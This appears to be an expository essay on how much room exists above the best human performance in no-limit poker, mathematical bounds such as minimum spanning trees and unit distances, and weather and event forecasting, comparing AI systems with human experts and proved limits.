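The four professionals' losses to Libratus imply that, as a group, they had an exploitability of at least about 147 mbb per hand in no-limit hold'em, give or take 39. There is no matching upper estimate. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb per hand, but players who try to win can be far more exploitable than that, as the competition programs show.

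### Language models at the table

Provost and colleagues tested language models on two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates equilibrium and beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand. Each model played 5,000 hands from a text description, and the scoring removed much of the luck. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in April and May 2026. They also tested the models with written expert advice. Before each decision, a conventional program classified the situation, selected the relevant advice and ruled out unsuitable actions.

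| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |
| A player who always folds, or checks when it can | 646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| The expert rules with no language model | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with expert rules | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 |

The uncertainty for the models from GPT-5.3 onward is roughly 20 to 65 mbb, so some of these differences may be chance, but the improvement since GPT-4 is not. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost about as much as a strong professional usually wins. This doesn't mean it plays as well as the professionals who lost 147 mbb to Libratus, because they faced a different opponent.

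GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so these losses reflect only value mistakes. It didn't exploit frequency mistakes, which the models probably make often. GPT-5.3 reraised before the first shared cards only when it held one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) also found that language models play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, deterministically and earn less than a program trained for it. GPT-5.3 also misread whether its two cards shared a suit in about 2% of hands.

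Other poker contests rank models only against one another. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a two-player tournament, and Vals AI's *Poker Agent* puts 17 models at ten-seat tables. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a minimum result against every opponent, so these tables have no clear performance ceiling.

Researchers could measure a minimum for a language model's exploitability because the model, unlike a professional, can face the same situation thousands of times without learning from it. But this would be expensive, because to use local best response they have to ask what the model would do with each of 1,326 possible hands, for each bet size considered. Li and colleagues paid about 30 cents per hand for GPT-5.5. At that price, testing 5,000 hands with a single bet size would cost up to $2 million, and more if the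 model answered inconsistently and the testers had to repeat each question.

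## Mathematics and algorithms with proved limits

The professionals' losses to Libratus set a minimum on how far they were from perfect poker, but nobody has a maximum. Many problems in mathematics and computer science have both, because a proof can limit how good any solution could be even when nobody knows the best one.

Suppose a courier company has so many addresses that nobody knows the shortest route. The best human planner has a route of 150 kilometres, a program has one of 130, and a mathematician has proved that every route is at least 90 kilometres long. The shortest route must then be between 90 and 130 kilometres, so the headroom above the planner is at least 20 kilometres and at most 60. A better program can raise the lower bound on headroom, and a better proof can reduce the upper bound. If the two bounds meet, the headroom is known exactly, without the exhaustive search that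 solved awari.

The kissing number problem shows how the proofs work. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Arranging spheres by hand shows that at least 12 fit in three-dimensional space. Each outer sphere has a circular patch of the central sphere's surface to itself, reaching 30 degrees from the point of contact. Each patch covers 6.7% of the surface, so at most 14 spheres fit. The kissing number is therefore 12, 13 or 14, and a much harder proof showed that it is 12.

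The area argument also works in spaces with more dimensions, but it becomes less precise:

| Dimensions | Maximum from the area argument | True kissing number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 34 | 24 |
| 8 | 788 | 240 |

The width of an interval is an upper limit on the headroom, not an estimate of it. In eight dimensions, for example, the maximum is 240 spheres, but the area argument alone would allow up to 548 more.

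### Minimum spanning trees

In November 2026, an AI system helped to close one of these intervals. If a utility knows the cost of every possible cable link between a set of towns, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns. Computer scientists judge an algorithm for finding it by how its running time grows with the number of possible links, *m*.

No algorithm can beat linear time, which means time proportional to *m*, because it cannot ignore any link whose removal would leave the towns connected. Suppose an algorithm never compared the cost of such a link with any other. The link would belong in the tree if it were the cheapest of all, but not if it were the most expensive. The algorithm's comparisons would have the same results in both cases, so it would give the same answer and be wrong in one of them. Every such link must therefore appear in at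 least one comparison. Since a comparison involves only two links, some networks require at least *m*/2 comparisons. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) attributes this bound to Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran.

Human researchers had been close to this limit for decades. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published an algorithm that makes random choices and takes linear time on average. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle published one without random choices. Its running time grows in proportion to *m* × α, where α grows extremely slowly with the size of the network. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

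Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, removed the factor α from the running time, and no algorithm can improve on the linear growth that remains. They wrote that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that whether the factor could be removed had been a huge open problem for decades.

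The best human algorithm had probably reached this ceiling long before. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that takes at most a constant factor longer than the best possible one, but nobody could work out how long the best possible one takes. The 2026 result implies that both take linear time. The AI-generated ideas therefore extended what people could prove, but the best human algorithm's running time had no headroom left beyond a constant factor.

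### What linear growth leaves open

In a linear-time algorithm, the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to the number of links, so an algorithm that makes two comparisons per link and one that makes a thousand both qualify. Kruskal's algorithm, a simple method from the 1950s, sorts the links by cost, which takes about 20 comparisons per link for a million links. According to Zadeh, the first explicit guarantee to follow from the new work was 944 comparisons per link. That guarantee is worse than sorting unless the network has around 2^944 links, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

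Zadeh lowered the guaranteed upper limit to 5.824 comparisons per link and proved that some networks need more than 1.641. The number required in the worst case is therefore between these two figures, which differ by a factor of 3.55.

A network of six towns, with all 15 possible links, shows why one comparison per link may not be enough:

1. There are ten ways to split the towns into two groups of three. For each split, make the three links inside one group the cheapest, the three inside the other group the next cheapest, and the nine links between the groups the most expensive.
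2. The minimum spanning tree leaves out the most expensive link in each group and includes the cheapest link between them. Finding these three links takes at least 2, 2 and 8 comparisons, or 12 in total.
3. Each of those 12 comparisons can go either way, so the algorithm needs at least 2^12, or 4,096, different sequences of outcomes for each split.
4. The finished tree reveals which split produced it, so no two splits can share a sequence. Ten splits need at least 40,960 sequences.
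5. Fifteen comparisons can produce only 2^15, or 32,768, sequences. For some sets of costs, the algorithm therefore needs a sixteenth.

Zadeh's bound of 1.641 comes from a more elaborate version of this argument for large networks with few links per town. The bound applies only to the number of comparisons, so it doesn't directly predict running times.

A related problem, finding the shortest routes from one town to all the others, still has a gap like the one minimum spanning trees had until November. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), written with help from GPT-6.2 Astra, comes close to linear time but does not reach it.

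### Unit distances and a wrong conjecture

Some limits are only conjectured, and one of the best known turned out to be wrong. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found that with a different spacing, the number of pairs in a grid can grow as *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant. This exponent is above 1 but approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so the exponent for the best arrangement would also approach 1.

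Proved limits were much higher. Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two common neighbours at distance 1. Erdős used this to show that the number of pairs at distance 1 grows no faster than *n*^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter later lowered the exponent to 4/3.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a simplified version of the proof, which works as follows:

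1. Take a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space where each point has many coordinates and each coordinate is itself a position on a flat surface.
2. Choose a lattice with many special steps, in which every coordinate moves by exactly one unit.
3. Keep only the lattice points inside a bounded region. From any point well inside it, every special step leads to another point in the set.
4. Keep just one coordinate of each point. The points now lie on an ordinary flat surface, and every special step still covers exactly one unit.

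Erdős's grid is the case with one coordinate. The new idea was to let the number of coordinates grow without limit. With suitable lattices, the number of special steps then grows fast enough to keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

| Result | Exponent of *n* |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grids | Above 1, but approaching it |
| Erdős's conjectured limit | Approaching 1 |
| The example worked out by Alon and colleagues | About 1 + 6 × 10^−38 |
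| Will Sawin's improvement | 1.014114 |
| Proved limit of Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter | 1.333 |

Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports Sawin's figure and confirms that the limit of 4/3 was still the best known in late May. Senger tried to lower it between 2015 and 2021 but got stuck.

Sawin's exponent covers about 4% of the distance from 1 to 4/3. Setting aside an unknown constant, *n*^1.014114 exceeds the 2*n* pairs of a plain grid only when *n* is above about 2 × 10^21. But anyone who had treated Erdős's conjecture as the ceiling would have concluded that the exponent could not rise, and Alon and colleagues say that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. Erdős's grids had been the best known arrangements for 80 years, which made them look closer to the ceiling than they were, much as Tinsley's record did for his checkers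 play before Chinook.

Computer scientists have also relied on conjectured limits. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once takes exponentially long in the worst case. Researchers derived many other limits from this hypothesis, but Aaronson writes that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it, so those limits have lost that support. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of another conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that, for many optimisation problems, this proof makes even slight improvements on a standard method of approximation NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can achieve them unless P = NP. Researchers had widely used both conjectures as limits before either was settled, so only a proof could show which one was true.

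### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Any single problem may be unusual, so it helps to test how often a machine can beat the human record across many problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs that produce candidate solutions. An automatic scorer grades each solution, and the language model modifies the more successful programs to produce the next generation. For kissing numbers, a candidate can be a list of points, which a scorer can grade by checking that every pair is far enough apart and counting the points.

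*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that the system rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. The improvements include new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. Earlier work with AlphaEvolve had raised the lower bound on the kissing number in one of the dimensions where the exact value is still unknown.

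An improvement on the record is the most informative outcome, because it gives a minimum for the headroom above human performance. If AlphaEvolve falls short of the record, we learn nothing about the ceiling from its result.

When the program matches the record, the record may already be the best possible, or people and the program may both have missed a better construction. The language model may also have seen the record construction in its training data. Only a proved bound equal to the record can rule out a better construction, so the large share of matches does not show that most of these problems have no headroom. At best, it suggests that few easy improvements were left for this kind of search.

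Such a search can miss results like the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. An automatic scorer can count the pairs one unit apart in an arrangement of a thousand points, but at that size an ordinary grid may well beat the arrangements that disproved the conjecture. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got AlphaEvolve to turn results for particular sizes into a general formula, which partly avoids this limitation. The disproof, however, came from reasoning about number theory.

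AlphaEvolve's 2025 results also understate what AI can now do. Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI broke a 48-year-old barrier in the study of how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional spaces. AI systems have also begun to prove new limits, which moves the other end of the interval.

### Loose bounds and selected problems

A proved limit may be so far from the best known solution that we learn very little from the interval between them. The permanent of an *n* × *n* table of numbers is an example. Computing it directly means multiplying together *n* numbers, one from each row and no two in the same column, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign, and computers can calculate it quickly.

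On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c*, which is stronger than OpenAI's. The best known method takes about 2^*n* operations.

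For a table with 1,024 rows, log *n* is 10 in base 2, and 10^(4/3) is about 21.5. If the constant is 1, the proved minimum is about 3 million operations, while the best known method takes a 309-digit number of operations. The result settles a question open since the late 1970s, but the ceiling for this task could be almost anywhere in that range.

The measured headroom also depends on which problems are chosen. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* describes a benchmark of hard research problems whose answers a program can check without a formal proof. Automatic checking makes scoring easy and reliable, but it favours systems that can test thousands of candidates. People may be much closer to such systems, or ahead of them, in mathematical work that no program can score, such as inventing a useful definition.

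Selection can also exaggerate the remaining headroom. Researchers rarely include a problem in a list of open problems if a proof already shows that the best known answer is optimal. These lists therefore mostly leave out problems where people have reached the limit, so the share of listed problems that AI improves is not an estimate for mathematics as a whole.

### Proofs that have no score

Kissing numbers and running times can be measured on a scale, but a proof is either correct or not. A program such as Lean checks every logical step and accepts or rejects the proof. There is usually no partial score before someone finds a proof, and no later proof can be more correct. A count of solved problems has no natural maximum either, because mathematicians keep posing new ones.

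Proofs can differ greatly in clarity, length and how much they help with other problems, but these qualities have no known limit. The AI's original unit distance proof had to control the behavior of many different prime numbers in the chosen number systems. Sawin noticed that one prime was enough, and Alon and colleagues call the AI's argument "unnecessarily subtle".

OpenAI's October release of 372 results went much further in this direction. Aaronson wrote the next day that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. Many of them had not been checked in Lean, though the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving that conjecture, found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. The proof gets full marks on a pass-or-fail test, but as an explanation it is well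 below what good human authors produce.

### The objection that solved problems are a proxy

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to measuring success by solved problems. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

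They argue that solved problems used to be a good proxy for understanding because solving a famous problem almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and turned into textbook material. When a machine produces the solution quickly and nobody develops the ideas in this way, a solved problem no longer guarantees that anyone understands more. On this view, the distance to a proved limit measures headroom in solving problems, and the headroom in understanding could be much larger or much smaller.

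Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, Nguyen considers that itself a discovery. Doğan shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for but also blames the profession. He argues that universities and journals have little reason to complain that machines have become very good at producing results, because they have long rewarded the number of results.

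In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, begins by describing how he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. A measure based on solved problems would score the attempt zero because it failed, but Gowers learned a lot from it, including a pattern in the differences between successive powers.

The medallists' concern seems right about the October release, at least in its first days. It fits the other two cases less well, because people built on the machine's solution soon after it appeared, though only after someone had rewritten it in a form others could use. Within weeks of the unit distance disproof, nine mathematicians had published a shorter and more general proof and Sawin had raised the exponent. Khanna and colleagues simplified the spanning tree proof themselves, and Zadeh adapted part of it to reduce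 the comparisons per link from 944 to 5.824.

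## Weather and event forecasting under irreducible uncertainty

A forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain has made no mistake if the day stays dry, as long as it rains on seven in ten such days. Chance decides part of the outcome, so even a perfect forecaster gets an imperfect average score. That score is the noise ceiling, and the headroom in forecasting is the gap between it and the best human score.

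### The Brier score of a perfect forecaster

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70%, which scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The average is

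0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*,

average Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The expected Brier score for a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the event's true probability and f is the forecast. The first term is noise, which no forecaster can reduce without new information. The second is the forecaster's error. Because this error is squared, a forecast that is off by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score.

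That hundredth of a point can matter a great deal. Someone who sold bets at 60% odds on such events would lose an average of 10 cents for every dollar the bets could pay out. It is also hard to detect, because the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a single question is either 0.07 in favour of the better one or 0.13 in favour of the worse one, depending on the outcome. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Frequent draws make differences between chess engines hard to detect in much the same way.

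The noise also depends on the mix of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts every rare event correctly but knows nothing about the toss-ups gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups gets a better score of about 0.1. Perfect knowledge of the rare events would lower the average by only 0.024 compared with forecasting the base rate.

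### Why the weather becomes unpredictable

Nobody forecasts the weather ten days ahead unaided, so the human benchmark is the best physics-based model people have built. The model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates forward in small time steps. The estimate is always slightly wrong because instruments are imperfect and don't measure the whole atmosphere, and the error grows as the model runs.

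Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how a tiny error spreads:

1. It grows extremely fast where clouds and storms release heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, two forecasts that began almost identically have unrelated patterns of cloud.
2. Waves in the air carry these differences outward, and they become differences in the larger winds.
3. The differences keep growing until they reach the scale of the whole planet, after about two weeks.

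How fast forecast errors grow depends on their scale. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors in early simulations of the global circulation doubled in about five days, while errors in structures the size of a thunderstorm double within minutes.

The two-week limit came from the five-day figure, which a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues took from one of the first models of the global atmosphere and extrapolated. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* concludes that the limit is a reasonable extrapolation from early models rather than a law of physics. The original papers it quotes are less definite than the later consensus. The 1966 report put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. In 1969, Edward Lorenz, who discovered this kind of chaos, suggested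 "perhaps three weeks" and warned that some assumptions behind the figure could not be rigorously defended.

In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the limit with a much better model in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They ran the main European weather model at a resolution of 9 kilometres, ten times from each of six dates, with slightly different starting conditions. The differences matched the real uncertainty in today's measurements in one set of runs and were a tenth as large in the other. Since the same model produced every run, the experiment shows what would happen if the model were perfect and only the starting data improved.

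Forecasts were useful for about 10 days with today's uncertainty about starting conditions, and for 13 to 15 days with a tenth of that uncertainty. A forecast counts as useful here as long as the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stays above 0.6. Thirty years earlier, forecasts were useful for only 7 days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reducing the starting error by 20% would add a day and halving it would add two.

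They fitted the growth of the error with the equation

d*ε*/d*t* = (*aε* + *b*)(1 − *ε*)

Here *ε* is the squared error as a fraction of its maximum, *a* is the growth rate of large-scale errors, and *b* is the error that small-scale processes such as storms keep feeding in. The term *b* creates the limit. The following table uses invented rates, with *a* at 0.5 per day, to show how long the error takes to reach half its maximum:

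| Starting error | No small-scale source (*b* = 0) | Small-scale source (*b* = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 days | 7.8 days |
| 0.01% | 18.4 days | 9.1 days |
| 0 | never | 9.2 days |

Without *b*, every hundredfold reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by another nine days, without limit. With *b*, the first such reduction adds 1.4 days and all later ones together add almost nothing. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that once the starting error was a tenth of today's, further reductions would add perhaps hours or minutes.

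The limit is shorter for smaller features, at under 3 days for those smaller than 200 kilometres and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000. One pair of runs with an American model at 3-kilometre resolution showed similar error growth, but both models could be wrong in the same way. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to the meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh, who questioned the study's method. Zhang and colleagues thought that better models would probably reveal faster error growth, which would make their limit slightly too long.

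### Skill beyond 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They looked for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecast:

1. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 estimate for a given day and compared the forecast with what happened next.
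2. They calculated how a change in each number of the starting state would affect the error.
3. They adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this up to 100 times.
4. They lengthened the forecast from two days to five, then eight and so on, and continued adjusting.

Adjusting the starting states of forecasts for 732 starting times in 2020 reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, extending the process to 32 days produced forecasts that were useful for 27.5 days by the 0.6 correlation standard. Their correlation with the actual weather stayed statistically significant until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that meteorologists expect in ERA5, so the new starting states were plausible.

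This is not a forecast, because the method needs to know the weather it is trying to predict. Vonich and Hakim state this and claim only that such starting states exist. But the existence of a good starting state may be weak evidence of predictability. For example, if you double a number between 0 and 1 every day and drop any whole number in front of the point, its binary digits move one place to the left each day. Anyone who flips a coin 30 times can write the results as the binary digits of a starting number, which will then "forecast" all 30 flips correctly. The coin is no more predictable, since the starting number contains the results.

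GraphCast is much more constrained than this. The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it reproduces, and the model can't turn an arbitrary state into arbitrary weather. But the method relies on high numerical precision. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, it stopped helping after about 14 days, and the researchers needed 64-bit numbers to go further.

The adjustments might also compensate for GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting the data. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather gained most at four days, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of this gap came from converting the data to Pangu-Weather's finer grid and leaving out variables that it doesn't accept, but much of the improvement still seems specific to GraphCast.

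### Whether AI models reproduce the growth of errors

The result also depends on whether GraphCast's errors grow as they would in the real atmosphere. If small-scale errors don't grow quickly in the model, it matches the case in the table's middle column, where better starting data always extends the forecast.

Selz and Craig tested six AI models by changing the starting conditions by a thousandth of today's uncertainty about them. For comparison, they used ICON, a physics-based model, which gave a predictability limit of 12 to 13 days for the threshold they chose. None of the AI models consistently reproduced the six features of error growth that they looked for. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, small errors grew no faster than large ones, which would imply that the weather has no limit of predictability. GraphCast showed faster early growth and a limit of 15 to 17 days, but Selz and Craig traced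 this to rounding errors in the computation. In two other models, similar noise disappeared when they ran the programs on a different type of processor.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones as they should, but the researchers report that the models poorly reproduced the fast initial growth. The evidence for this weakness comes mainly from NeuralGCM-ENS, because small-scale errors in the other three models started near their maximum and had little room to grow.

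A likely cause is the models' training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that data with coarse steps in space and time leaves out the small, fast processes that make errors grow. Their clearest evidence comes from a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 copies of the same network on versions of the system's output that varied in completeness. The copy trained on the complete data showed fast error growth like that of the equations, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the copy trained on the coarsest data.

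They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24 hours or 1 hour at a time. The 24-hour version missed the fast error growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version showed something like that growth and gave useful forecasts for only 2 days. This test is less clean because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often, so its mistakes may simply accumulate. Still, the two experiments together suggest that AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of storms on large-scale weather without simulating each storm's errors. According to Chen and colleagues, AI models now beat the best physics-based models by common measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

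Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing growth differently. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, in which case leaving them out of the AI models would be justified and the atmosphere would be predictable for a month. Selz and Craig consider the physics-based models more reliable on this question. Their view has more support for now, because the 30-day result relied on starting states found with hindsight and transferred poorly to a second model. But nobody has shown that such starting states cannot be found from observations available when the forecast is made, so the two-week limit is still an estimate, not a proved bound.

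### AI systems and superforecasters

No equations govern elections or interest rates, so forecasts of them have to be compared with those of human forecasters. The strongest are superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies use the combined forecast of a group of superforecasters as the standard, and that reaching it does not mean predicting everything correctly.

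ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main live comparison of AI and human forecasters. Its questions cover only events that haven't happened yet, so AI systems can't have seen the answers in their training data. It generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes market questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast one-off events.

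Two posts from the Forecasting Research Institute compare AI models with superforecasters. Both adjust scores for question difficulty so that forecasters who answered different questions can be ranked together, and lower scores are better. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, reported a score of 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, with AI scores improving by about 0.016 a year. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from early 2026, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close that November.

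The gap appears to have closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had reported that superforecasters led on those questions, 80.3 to 75.8. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July.

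The systems from Cassi and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but that doesn't rule out a real gap in accuracy. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the Google DeepMind system, the figure was 14%.

The human baseline is also old. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and that a statistical adjustment has carried their score forward since. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

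Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) used results from the forecasting platform Metaculus to estimate that the best AI systems would score about 31, behind top professionals at 36, and would catch up in about six months. Several people in the field told the blog that this underestimated AI's progress.

Some earlier claims of parity relied on events that had already happened. *AIA Forecaster* reported that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives scores of 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters. The system could search the web, and its developers found leaked answers in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test against market prices, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

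### How much better anyone could be

The Forecasting Research Institute treats the superforecasters' score as a human reference point that AI may pass, but gives no figure for the best possible score. Their score of 0.081 is the sum of noise and error, which sets crude limits on the headroom. Nobody can beat it by more than 0.081, and if all of it were noise, the superforecasters would already be forecasting as well as possible. This would happen if, for instance, every question had a true probability of about 9% or 91% and they knew which.

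If AI scores kept improving by 0.016 a year from the superforecasters' level, they would reach zero in about five years. A score of zero would require certainty about every outcome, so improvement has to slow before then. As with the draw rates in chess, the trend doesn't show where it will flatten.

Market prices provide another benchmark, since they combine what many people know. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by August 11, 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions would have scored better by copying that price. After a correction for running 527 tests at once, no forecaster had significantly beaten it. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest.

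This could mean that prices are close to the noise ceiling, but the test would miss a modest advantage. If 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% standard. The correction guards against this by requiring much stronger evidence from each forecaster. Even at the usual standard, a forecaster who is better by 0.01 may need hundreds of questions to show it.

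The underlying difficulty is that nobody can observe a true probability. An election happens once, and if a candidate wins, the result is compatible with a true chance of 60% or 95%. Researchers can check whether events that a forecaster rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time, a property called calibration. But calibration doesn't show that the forecaster is at the ceiling. Suppose that half of those events really had a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance:

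| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 60% every time | 0.22 |
| Says 70% every time | 0.21 |
| Can tell the two kinds apart and says 90% or 50% | 0.17 |
| Knows every outcome | 0 |

The forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but could still improve by 0.04. That forecaster's record would not show this until someone else learned to tell the two kinds of event apart.

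*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that the wrong outcome is sometimes recorded for a question, which adds noise to the scores. If that happened to 2% of questions, a forecaster who knew every real outcome would still get a Brier score of 0.02, which is more than the gap between AI and superforecasters in early 2026.

### What more intelligence adds and what more data adds

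In the example, better judgement moves a forecast from 60% to 70% and reduces the error by 0.01. Telling the two kinds of event apart reduces it by another 0.04. If the difference between them appears only in an unpublished poll, the ceiling is 0.21 for anyone without the poll. If the difference is in public records but hard to find, a more capable forecaster could find it, and the ceiling is 0.17. A noise ceiling therefore depends on the information available, and it is often unclear how much that information reveals.

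Some of AI's recent progress comes from collecting more information. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current material, discards anything irrelevant or outdated, and combines forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI may have an advantage on dataset questions because looking up large amounts of data helps answer them. A person who put in the time could do this too, so a lead on these questions partly reflects effort.

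In weather forecasting, researchers can more cleanly separate the effect of the starting data from that of the model. Zhang and colleagues assumed a perfect model and improved only the starting data, which extended the forecast range by up to five days. Faster thinking alone cannot reproduce that gain, which requires better measurements or better ways of estimating the state of the atmosphere from existing ones. The experiments with coarse and complete training data also show that more detailed data does not always help.

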